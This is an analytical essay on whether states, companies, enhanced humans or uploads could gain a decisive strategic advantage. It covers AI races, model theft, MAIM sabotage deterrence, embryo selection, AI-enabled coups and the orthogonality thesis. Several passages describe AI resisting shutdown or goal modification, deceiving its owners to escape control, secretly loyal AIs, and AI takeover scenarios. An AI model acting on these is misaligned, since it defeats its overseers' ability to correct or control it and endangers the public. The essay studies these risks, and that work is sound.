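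A small improvement in an AI's ability could also make research much faster. Suppose a rival's AI can do 90 per cent of AI research and the front-runner's can do 99 per cent, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Even if the AIs worked instantly, research could go at most 10 times faster at the rival and 100 times faster at the front-runner. The two AIs might look almost equally good in tests, and Christiano's rivals would then be less well protected than they thought.

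### Level 30 against level 15

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that countries should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. A decisive advantage may require a wide gap in AI capability. If it took level 30 against level 15, for example, having level 30 AI would not give anyone control over a rival with level 29. People who favour a race, they write, seem to imagine that some level of AI is enough to defeat anyone with weaker AI, even if it is only one level weaker, in which case reaching that level first would be decisive. The levels are only an illustration, and nobody knows how wide the gap would have to be.

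Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect that a wide gap between rivals would be hard to open. They cite Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier technologies with uses throughout the economy that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast an AI could manufacture them. They also cite Brundage and Werner on diminishing returns. If each further gain requires much more data and computing power than the last, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it.

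The reply is that an AI might escape the diminishing returns to data and computing power if it improved itself by finding more efficient algorithms. The front-runner could then go from level 15 to level 30 while its rivals were still at 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible and call the likelihood of a large lead an open question.

They add, however, that an intelligence explosion might not benefit the country that started it. A state can hold a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and people have less time for caution and testing when each AI quickly builds a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that human oversight would be minimal while AI systems designed their own successors. The rapid progress that would give one country the widest lead would therefore also make it most likely to lose control of its AI.

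This is a good reason for a government to doubt that it would win, but a weaker reason to think that nobody would, because the AI might take the advantage for itself. Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also warn that a superintelligence that escapes human control might come to rule states. Loss of control could also leave no one in charge, for instance if people gradually handed their power to many competing systems. The argument is therefore stronger evidence against a state gaining a decisive advantage than against anyone, including an AI, gaining one.

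### Theft and copying

A follower could steal the leader's AI model instead of making its own discoveries. It would only need the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that stores what the model has learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that quick fixes could bring these companies to level four or five within a few months.

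A competitor can copy a model without breaking in by asking it many questions through the ordinary paid service and training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The result may be worse than the original, but the competitor saves much of the work of catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention recent accusations that a company had done this to a rival.

Stolen weights are of little use to someone who lacks the computers to run the model or the skill to improve it, though an AI might increasingly supply the skill. A theft also closes the gap only on the day it happens. If the leader's capability doubles every two weeks, a copy stolen six weeks ago is an eighth as capable as the leader's present model. To keep up, the thief would have to steal repeatedly or have the stolen model improve itself as fast as the original does. And theft helps only the thief. If China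 copied an American system, the two countries might restrain each other, but both might still be able to dominate everyone else.

The leader could defend itself by improving its security, perhaps with AIs that find and repair flaws in its software. But such AIs could also find flaws to exploit, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that strong security would take so much time and effort that a company would become less competitive. The leader might therefore have to give up part of its lead to protect the rest.

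A company can stop distillation more easily, by not selling its best model. It could use that model for its own research and sell a weaker one. It would lose revenue, as Hanson would point out, though sales of the weaker model could cover part of the loss. Like the hoarders in Kokotajlo's model, the company could still use everyone else's published discoveries.

### Sabotage and the threat of it

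A state that could not keep up might try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on this possibility, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. They expect that no major power would stand by while a rival was about to build superintelligence. The threatened power could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort fire missiles at the rival's data centres. If every power knew this, none would have much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence.

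Dan Hendrycks, one of the proposal's three authors, and Adam Khoja defend it in a later essay. They argue that AI projects are easy targets, because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would disable a dangerous project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this closer to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Such sabotage would work even if the victim never found out who was responsible.

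Hendrycks and colleagues think that an unstable form of this deterrence will arise by default and that governments should make it more stable. States would agree in advance on which AI projects they would tolerate and how they would escalate if a rival went beyond that. They would also allow inspections and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter "intelligence recursion", by which they mean AI research carried out entirely by AIs.

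*Against racing to AGI* helps explain why states might need deterring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign rough payoffs to two countries that each choose whether to race. After allowing for their doubts about a decisive advantage, they get the following numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

Each number is the payoff to the country that chooses between the rows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a country does equally well either way if its rival holds back. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a government unsure of what its rival would do would still race. Only the order of the numbers is meant to be meaningful, not their size, but that order suggests that doubts about the prize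 are not enough to prevent a race. Countries would also need some assurance that their rivals were holding back, which deterrence or an agreement might provide.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that states would be frightened enough for MAIM to work. Each power must believe that some rival takes superintelligence seriously and will act, and that the rival's action will either succeed or lead to total war. He notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is harder to recognize than a bomb, and a government might prefer to believe that nothing much was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the job of intelligence and cyber agencies already includes spying on foreign AI projects and preparing attacks on them. So a state would probably have the means to act, but its leaders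 would still have to decide to take the risk.

Timing is another difficulty. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis explains that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish anyone who crosses it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he fears that AI-run research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks of crossing the line, before anyone could respond. They answer that most projections allow months to years. They also deny that a red line has to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

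Their answer on timing is in tension with their own worry that a state might gain an overwhelming advantage soon after it lets AIs take over its research. If the process takes years, rivals have time to sabotage it, but they also have time to catch up. If it takes weeks, rivals have the least time to intervene, even though their reason to do so is strongest. MAIM works best when the leader's project is fast enough to frighten its rivals but slow enough that they can still stop it.

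The threat might also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because having to spend heavily on protecting its project would slow the racing state down, and its refusal to negotiate would give others an early warning.

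Even if a state attacked, it might not gain much time. Mowshowitz expects developers to keep backups and suspects that sabotage would delay a project by only a few months. Insiders would also have fewer chances to sabotage the project as AIs did more of the work and checked it for errors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely done very serious damage, even in wars between states skilled at them. If AI projects became hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles might be the only option left, and a state that fired them at a nuclear power would risk nuclear war. Developers might also eventually stop needing giant data centres, because algorithms and chips keep improving and training can be spread over many sites. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI for a time but not stop it for good.

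Rivals would have to know which AI projects were dangerous. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong, so a state might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a confrontation over AI could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the targets could include energy infrastructure as well as data centres, so a strike might affect far more than an AI laboratory.

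Sabotage might even help the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include trying to slow competitors down in their definition of racing, and the country with the best AI may also be the best at hacking. If it could disrupt its rivals' projects while protecting its own, its lead would grow.

### How long leads last now

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that any state could get far enough ahead to cause such a crisis, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. The research organization Epoch AI tracks such gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of language models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's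 dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

A model can lose the top position to its own maker's next model, so a company's lead over its rivals may last longer than seven weeks. One country's lead over another is certainly longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. American companies therefore keep a closer check on one another than China does. If the American government merged the country's leading AI projects, the nearest rival might be seven months behind.

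Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so how far open models lag behind closed ones indicates how soon the rest of the world gets what the leaders have. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures support Hanson and Christiano, because followers have stayed close behind the leaders throughout a period of rapid progress. But the same lag now means a larger gap in capability than it did before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A seven-month lag was therefore a gap of about 5 points at the earlier pace and is about 9 at the later one. Nobody knows how large a lead in points a country would need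 to overpower another.

If AIs took over AI research, the difference could become far larger. If capability doubled every two weeks, a steady seven-week lead would make the front-runner about 11 times as capable as its follower. Kokotajlo came to see that the lead may shrink if both sides speed up by the same means. It may instead grow if only the leader has AIs that can do research alone. Hendrycks and Khoja take this possibility seriously partly because the heads of leading AI companies do. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that a company or country might turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". Amodei has a commercial interest in what AI can do, so his statement is better evidence of what companies are attempting than of whether they will succeed.

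Epoch's figures also depend on what companies choose to release. Either the leader or a rival could be keeping its best model for its own research, so the true gap might be much larger or smaller than the index suggests. Leads may be short now partly because companies publish some of their research and sell access to their best models, and competitors can learn from both. If the leaders stopped publishing and selling access, rivals would have to match systems they could not buy or test, which might take much longer than seven weeks.

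## Whether one enhanced person could gain one

A single person starts much further behind than a company or a state. Even the cleverest person has only one brain and a limited working day, and must persuade or pay others to do nearly everything. Technology might loosen these limits by improving the brain, moving the mind onto a computer, or giving one person an enormous workforce of AIs to command.

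### Drugs, implants and selected embryos

Drugs and implants have so far done little to make healthy people cleverer. Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025), in *Augmentation Nation*, distinguish "optimization", which brings people up to the limit of human biology, from "enhancement", which takes them beyond it. They list the wakefulness drug modafinil, brain-computer interfaces and gene editing among the technologies for improving cognition. But a drug that keeps a tired officer alert mostly restores the judgement he would have had after a good sleep. Brain implants have mainly helped paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. An implant might one day give a healthy person faster access to software, but rivals could use the same software with a keyboard.

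The gains from embryo selection are easier to estimate. During in vitro fertilization (IVF), a clinic fertilizes several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. It can then give each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gain in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) by simulating ten million couples. They assumed that predicted IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half the standard deviation of IQ in the whole population.

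A short formula gives the same results:

Gain in IQ points = 15 × i(n) × √(v/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and i(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The variable v is the share of the variance in IQ that the score can predict. The formula halves v because siblings have only about half the genetic variance of the population. Shulman and Bostrom in effect assume that v is one half.

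Later estimates were lower. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern pooled studies of common genetic variants and found that the variants account for about a third of the variance in intelligence scores. Choosing the best of ten embryos would gain only about 9 IQ points even with a perfect predictor based on those variants, and about 3 with the best predictor available in 2016. The table applies the formula to other numbers of embryos.

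| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Score that predicts a third of the variance | Best score in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 9.4 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 15.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 19.7 points | 6.3 points |

Real patients would gain less, because a round of IVF typically yields about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern modelled these losses using data on two groups of patients, and the gain fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. Genetic prediction has probably improved since then. A reader of the online magazine Aporia reports that a calculator from Herasight, which sells embryo screening, gives a gain of about 7 points for the best of ten embryos. That figure is a seller's claim, and it assumes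 that the chosen embryo implants. By the formula, a gain that large would require a score that predicts about 18 per cent of the variance.

Much larger gains would require new methods. If laboratories could make eggs from ordinary body cells, parents could choose among hundreds of embryos, and Gwern thinks this could raise a trait by one or two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 IQ points. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos each round would add less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. The larger figure has no clear meaning, because an IQ score ranks a person within a population and nobody has ever been that far above the average. Gwern warns that iterated selection still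 needs many laboratory breakthroughs and might cost between $1 million and $100 million. Gene editing is already possible, but each edit adds little, and scientists generally do not know which variants cause the differences that polygenic scores predict.

These methods would be a slow way to seek power. Adults cannot use embryo selection on themselves, and a child conceived in 2026 would not turn 30 until at least 2056. The child may also have no interest in ruling anyone. Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects from embryo selection over 50 years, although they thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could eventually allow very large changes.

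The enhanced person would also have many equals. A gain of 24 points would take an average child to a level that about one person in nineteen already reaches. If IQ follows a normal distribution even at the extremes, about a quarter of a million people would score 160 or more, and none of them has decisive power. Simple embryo selection costs only a few thousand dollars on top of IVF, so many parents could buy it. Not all of them would want to. Surveys cited in the EA Forum entry *Iterated embryo selection* found that between 13 and 28 per cent of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Gwern expects that if IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would come to dominate elite positions. That would create a privileged class whose members competed with one another.

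States are also competing. Davis and colleagues describe programmes in the United States, China and Russia, and think China could be the leading innovator in biological enhancement by 2030. Much of their evidence on China and Russia comes from public statements and reports about secretive projects. They have in mind soldiers with better endurance or night vision, which would strengthen an army without making any one person able to outwit everyone else.

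### Does intelligence bring personal power?

Even a large gain in intelligence might not bring a person much power. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples from earlier research on intelligence and leadership, and found a correlation of 0.27 after statistical corrections. Intelligence therefore accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in leadership. If the relationship is linear, people with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the mean, should on average be about half a standard deviation above the mean in leadership.

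The pattern is similar for income and wealth. Using a long-running survey of a large group of Americans born near the end of the baby boom, Zagorsky (2007) found that each extra IQ point went with $234 to $616 more income a year when other factors were equal, but found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top one per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

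Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish politicians also scored above average on the same kind of military test. But a modest advantage on a test does not enable someone to take office at will. Wealthy parents, ambition, charm and luck also help people win office, and many of the most intelligent people prefer other fields, such as mathematics, to politics.

All these studies compare people within the ordinary human range, so they are good evidence that an extra 10 or 20 points would not make someone a ruler. The samples included no one who surpassed Einstein as far as Einstein surpassed a child, so the studies are weak evidence about what such a mind could do.

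### One upload that improves itself

An upload might eventually reach that level. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considers the case where people learn to upload minds before anyone builds human-level AI. A successful upload would keep the original person's memories, skills and values, and it would be much easier to enhance than a brain because one could run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its design. Beyond some point, the upload might work out how to improve itself and start an intelligence explosion.

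If this happened suddenly, one upload might become superhumanly intelligent while everyone else stayed at roughly the human level. Bostrom suggests that it could quickly invent new technologies and, if it wanted to, prevent anyone else from uploading. The future might then reflect the preferences of one selfish individual. He calls this outcome a "shriek", a future in which humanity's successors achieve only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. He gives no separate probability for it but thinks the shrieks he describes together have a substantial probability.

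Speed alone would be a great advantage. An upload that ran 1,000 times faster than a brain could do almost three years' thinking in a day. It could also copy itself, and each new copy would start with every skill it had learned, without twenty years of childhood and education. It could experiment on itself by changing a copy, testing it and restoring a backup if the change did harm. Embryo selection, by contrast, takes about a generation to show whether a change worked.

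Hardware limits how much of this an upload could do. If running one upload at normal speed takes C operations a second, and the upload controls computers that perform H operations a second, then:

Number of copies × speed of each copy ≤ H/C

Nobody knows what C is. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁸ operations a second if a simplified model of firing neurons is enough, and about 10²² if the emulation must include the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell. An advanced AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one upload might need a thousand chips or ten million. If it needed ten million, the first upload would be an ordinary person who was extremely expensive to run.

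The upload would also depend on whoever owned those chips. They could pause it, refuse it more computing power or restore an earlier version. To escape their control, it would have to persuade or deceive them, as an AI would in the takeover scenarios of Bostrom and Sotala. A billionaire who owned the laboratory could arrange to be scanned first, but his upload would still need engineers and electricity.

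Rival uploads are another obstacle. A team that can scan one brain can probably scan a second, so Bostrom's upload would have to pull ahead before its makers uploaded anyone else. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which no upload pulls ahead and huge numbers of them compete for work. The upload's own copies could also become rivals. Bostrom's upload is selfish, so each copy might care more about its own survival than about the original's plans. The original could try to edit the copies to be obedient, but it would need to know how to change a mind's loyalties without damaging its abilities.

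Researchers are very far from being able to upload a person. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small roundworm in 1986. In 2024, researchers published a map of the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. These wiring maps also leave out much of what a working emulation would need, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes as the animal learns.

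AI has advanced much faster than uploading, and this weakens Bostrom's scenario more than any of the technical obstacles do. He supposed that uploads would come before human-level AI. If human-level AI comes first, companies and governments will already have machines that think quickly, copy themselves and help design their successors by the time the first upload exists.

### A ruler who needs no helpers

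Someone who commanded such machines would not need to become any smarter. Bostrom mentions in the same paper that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could choose the system's goals and impose their own values on the world. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in detail that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without needing other people's cooperation.

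Even dictators have always needed many helpers. Interviewing Davidson on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Rob Wiblin points out that Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes or carry the army's guns himself. A ruler has to keep enough officials and soldiers content, because they could refuse an order or support someone else. If AIs did nearly all the useful work in the economy and the armed forces, a ruler they obeyed could largely ignore what people thought.

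Davidson believes this could also reverse one of the causes of democracy. Industrial countries gained an advantage from an educated, free population, which gave their rulers a reason to look after it. A country whose machines did the work would no longer need its people in the same way. Hadshar makes a similar point in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. People can now sell or withhold their labour, and no one can easily take it from them. A would-be ruler who needs millions of workers therefore cannot do things that nearly all of them would find abhorrent.

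Hadshar adds that AI would make it much easier to turn money into work. A billionaire who hires people has to match them to jobs they can do and are willing to do, and organizations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With enough computing power, he could instead run more copies of an AI. If those copies earned him more money, he could spend it on running more.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help someone to seize power.

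- Exclusive access means that one person or group can use AI much more capable than anyone else's, for instance to plan, persuade or design weapons.
- Singular loyalty means that AIs openly obey one person instead of the law or an institution.
- Secret loyalty means that AIs seem to respect the law and serve society but covertly advance one person's interests.

Exclusive access could begin inside an AI company. Davidson expects the cost of developing leading AI systems to keep the number of developers small, and thinks a government might merge them for national security. If a developer were the first to automate AI research, it might be the only one with the best systems for about a year. It could run hundreds of millions of copies of AIs as capable as the best human experts. Davidson estimates that a leader who diverted one per cent of the computing power could have the equivalent of a million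 clever, hard-working people secretly planning how to seize power.

Today, hundreds of people help build a leading AI model, and some of them would probably notice and report an attempt to make it serve one person. If obedient AIs replaced them, the person in charge could choose the next model's values without consulting any colleagues. He could make it secretly loyal to him, and it could then make its successors loyal too. Companies, ministries and armies that adopted these systems would unknowingly give him influence over their work.

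Davidson points out that ambitious people have often seized power without AI. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, though mostly outside mature democracies. Elected leaders have also removed the checks on their own power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years. These cases show that people will try to take power when they can. They are weaker evidence that AI would let them succeed in countries where coups have been very rare.

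In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that military AI openly loyal to a head of state could be enough for that leader to take over. The leader could insist, perhaps during a confrontation with another country, that autonomous weapons obey their commander-in-chief just as earlier weapons did. Critics would see the danger, but a powerful leader might overrule them. He could then gradually start ignoring courts and protesters, because he would no longer depend on soldiers who could refuse his orders. The armed forces would first have to replace most of their soldiers with machines, which would take time and happen in public view, but the plan wouldn't require brilliant strategy from an AI.

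Davidson finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough to seize power without loyal AIs in the government or armed forces. The most obvious use of that access would be to get advice on how to place loyal AIs there. Without them, a plotter might have to build a new army quickly in automated factories, which would depend on much stronger claims about what superintelligence can do. Davidson also suspects that AI will become good at persuasion before political strategy. A model can learn what persuades people from the many conversations in its training data, but a political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and the reason may never be clear.

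He calls a takeover by an AI company even more speculative. Fruit companies helped bring down governments in poor countries, but he knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to seize power. Such a company would have needed trained soldiers, who were loyal to the state, and would have faced competing suppliers. Both obstacles would disappear if one AI company supplied the armed forces with weapons that needed no soldiers.

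Hadshar thinks power could also become concentrated without a coup. In one of her scenarios, the United States still holds elections, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Voters no longer have jobs and elect whoever promises the most generous state payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Citizens grow richer and may not notice how little their votes now matter.

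### Why the plan might fail

Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving at the level it had reached in December 2025. The argument concerns future systems that can replace most human workers. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold its Claude Mythos model from the public is nevertheless a real example of exclusive access. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. *The coup that arrived early* goes further and suggests that the dangers Davidson and his colleagues described have begun to appear. But disrupting a country's computers is much easier than governing the country and would require at most a major strategic advantage.

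Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asks why other people would not use their own AI to stop the plotter. Davidson's answer depends on one developer getting far ahead. Leads at the top of Epoch AI's index now typically last about seven weeks, so exclusive access might be brief. It could last longer if automated research widened the gap, or if the plotter controlled the government and could forbid others to use comparable systems.

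Almost everyone would have a reason to resist. Hadshar acknowledges that the losers would include some of today's elites and the staff of AI companies that had fallen behind. She replies that people might not understand what was happening in time, especially if the AI they relied on for information was biased, and she doubts that a shared danger will suddenly make everyone sensible. She also thinks AI could help a large majority organize more quickly than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts disaster from concentrated power has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. Davidson and Hadshar offer explanations, but these are untested scenarios.

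Preventing one kind of takeover may also make another easier. Hadshar gives the example of inspecting AI models for secret loyalties, which could stop a company from staging a coup but could also stop a well-meaning company from adding a way to disable its systems if a government misused them. Similarly, close government oversight of AI companies would restrain their executives but give officials more control over the technology.

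The plotter would also have to trust his own AIs. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who tried to seize power with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize it themselves, because he would have given them the necessary weapons and authority and could not easily use people to watch over them. Davidson agrees that a president who mistakenly believed his AIs were loyal would be preparing the way for an AI takeover.

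Most of Davidson's scenarios end with control of one country. Its ruler would hold a decisive strategic advantage only if that country could also overpower the others, despite the obstacles that rival states could put in its way. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, allow that nearly all global power could end up with one person, but present this as the extreme case.

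### Comparing the three routes

The most plausible way for one person to gain decisive power is to control AI. Companies are already trying to build the machines this would require, and a president or chief executive could control them without changing their own brain. Biological enhancement is the least plausible way, because it offers small gains to many families and takes decades to work. An uploaded mind could in principle gain far more ability than an enhanced child, but no one can make one yet, and the first may arrive too late to get ahead of AI.

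Unlike a person who commanded AIs, an upload would do its own thinking, so it would not have to trust another mind much cleverer than itself. A ruler with an AI workforce might end up in charge only in name, like Google in Sotala's scenario. The routes could also combine, because capable AI might do the research that uploading and iterated embryo selection still need. Someone who gained power by commanding AI could then use the AI to enhance himself and keep the enhancement technology from everyone else.

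## The view that bad motives are not needed for disaster

An AI or a person with decisive power might do terrible harm without wanting to hurt anyone. Writers on AI risk make this argument mainly about AI, because nearly everyone cares about at least some other people, whereas an AI might care about nobody. The argument has three premises.

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. An agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, including one that gives human welfare no weight. This is the orthogonality thesis.
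2. By instrumental convergence, a capable agent has a reason to seek survival, resources and freedom from interference, almost whatever it ultimately wants.
3. People need many of the same resources, and they may try to stop the agent or change its goal.

If all three are true, an agent that gives human welfare no weight and can override people would probably harm them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

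### Paperclips and anthills

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, warned that an AI with harmless goals might still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies he said will appear in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He expected almost all such systems to protect their goals from modification, and also described drives to avoid harm to themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom later refined the idea and named it instrumental convergence.

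An AI could seek resources and resist being switched off without anyone programming it to. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't prove theorems when it isn't running.

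The best-known illustration of this argument is Bostrom's 2003 description of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. It would kill people without hating them, like the AI that covered the world's farmland with factories.

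Rendall and colleagues quote a similar point by the physicist Stephen Hawking. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project can flood an anthill without hating ants, and the project may even be a worthy one, like the green energy project in Hawking's example. But people have flooded many valleys without wiping out ants, because no dam builder has a use for the whole planet. An AI that was merely indifferent to people would threaten all of them only if its plans were much larger in scale than a dam.

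Rendall and colleagues also point out that an AI could be dangerous in this way without being conscious, though people often assume otherwise. It would only have to be good at choosing actions that advanced its goal.

### Would a superintelligence know better?

Turning the world into paperclips seems stupid, and a superintelligence is by definition not stupid. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung examines two ways to develop this thought into a serious objection to the orthogonality thesis.

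One argument is that moral reasoning depends on much the same abilities as other reasoning, so a superintelligence that surpasses people at everything else should also surpass them at ethics. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that it should be able to ask whether its own goals make sense, as people can. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and he cites research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers might find it hard to build a generally intelligent machine that didn't respond to moral considerations.

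In a blog summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about machines, because those scientists also had human feelings and upbringings, and either might explain their opposition better than their intelligence does.

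Dung replies that knowing what is right is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone, yet still want only paperclips. It might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wanted to hurt you.

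But people do sometimes change their deepest goals. Dung answers that they do not give up basic drives, such as those for food and air, and that an AI's final goal may be more like one of these. Bostrom concedes that his argument may not apply to people, who have many competing drives and may have no single top goal. An AI trained on human writing might have a similar mix of drives, in which case its goals could be less stable than the paperclip maker's. An upload would start with the original person's drives, so the argument applies less neatly to an enhanced human mind than to a machine built for one purpose.

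The other objection, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström, combines three claims: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what was right and be motivated to do it.

These claims have respectable support. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, and 45 per cent favoured the opposite view. But Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer may accept both claims than these figures suggest.

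Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not protect anyone, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict how a machine will behave. A professor of ethics might give superb advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it. A strict internalist would say that the professor does not really make moral judgements, but would not deny that such a professor could exist. In the same way, a superintelligence might declare that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and the internalist would conclude only that it had not really judged killing to be wrong.

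Müller and Cannon also object that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept that skill at achieving goals can be combined with almost any goal. But they think that only an AI with a richer, more general intelligence could threaten humanity, and that such an AI would examine its goals and try to make them coherent. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without this kind of self-examination. If general intelligence and dangerous goals often occur together in people, they could also occur together in machines.

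Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to good behaviour. An AI might find it useful to treat people well, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none is likely to be enough unless designers deliberately bring it about. An AI is most likely to find kindness useful while people can still reward or punish it, so this motive would be weakest in an AI that held a decisive advantage.

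Dung's replies convincingly defend the orthogonality thesis, which claims only that intelligence and bad goals can coexist. They do not show how often the AIs people actually build would combine the two.

### Which goals an AI might really have

Bales and colleagues report an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He argues that human intentions, training methods and the available data will all limit which goals future AIs have, so those goals will not be drawn at random from every possible goal. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true but have little bearing on any real machine.

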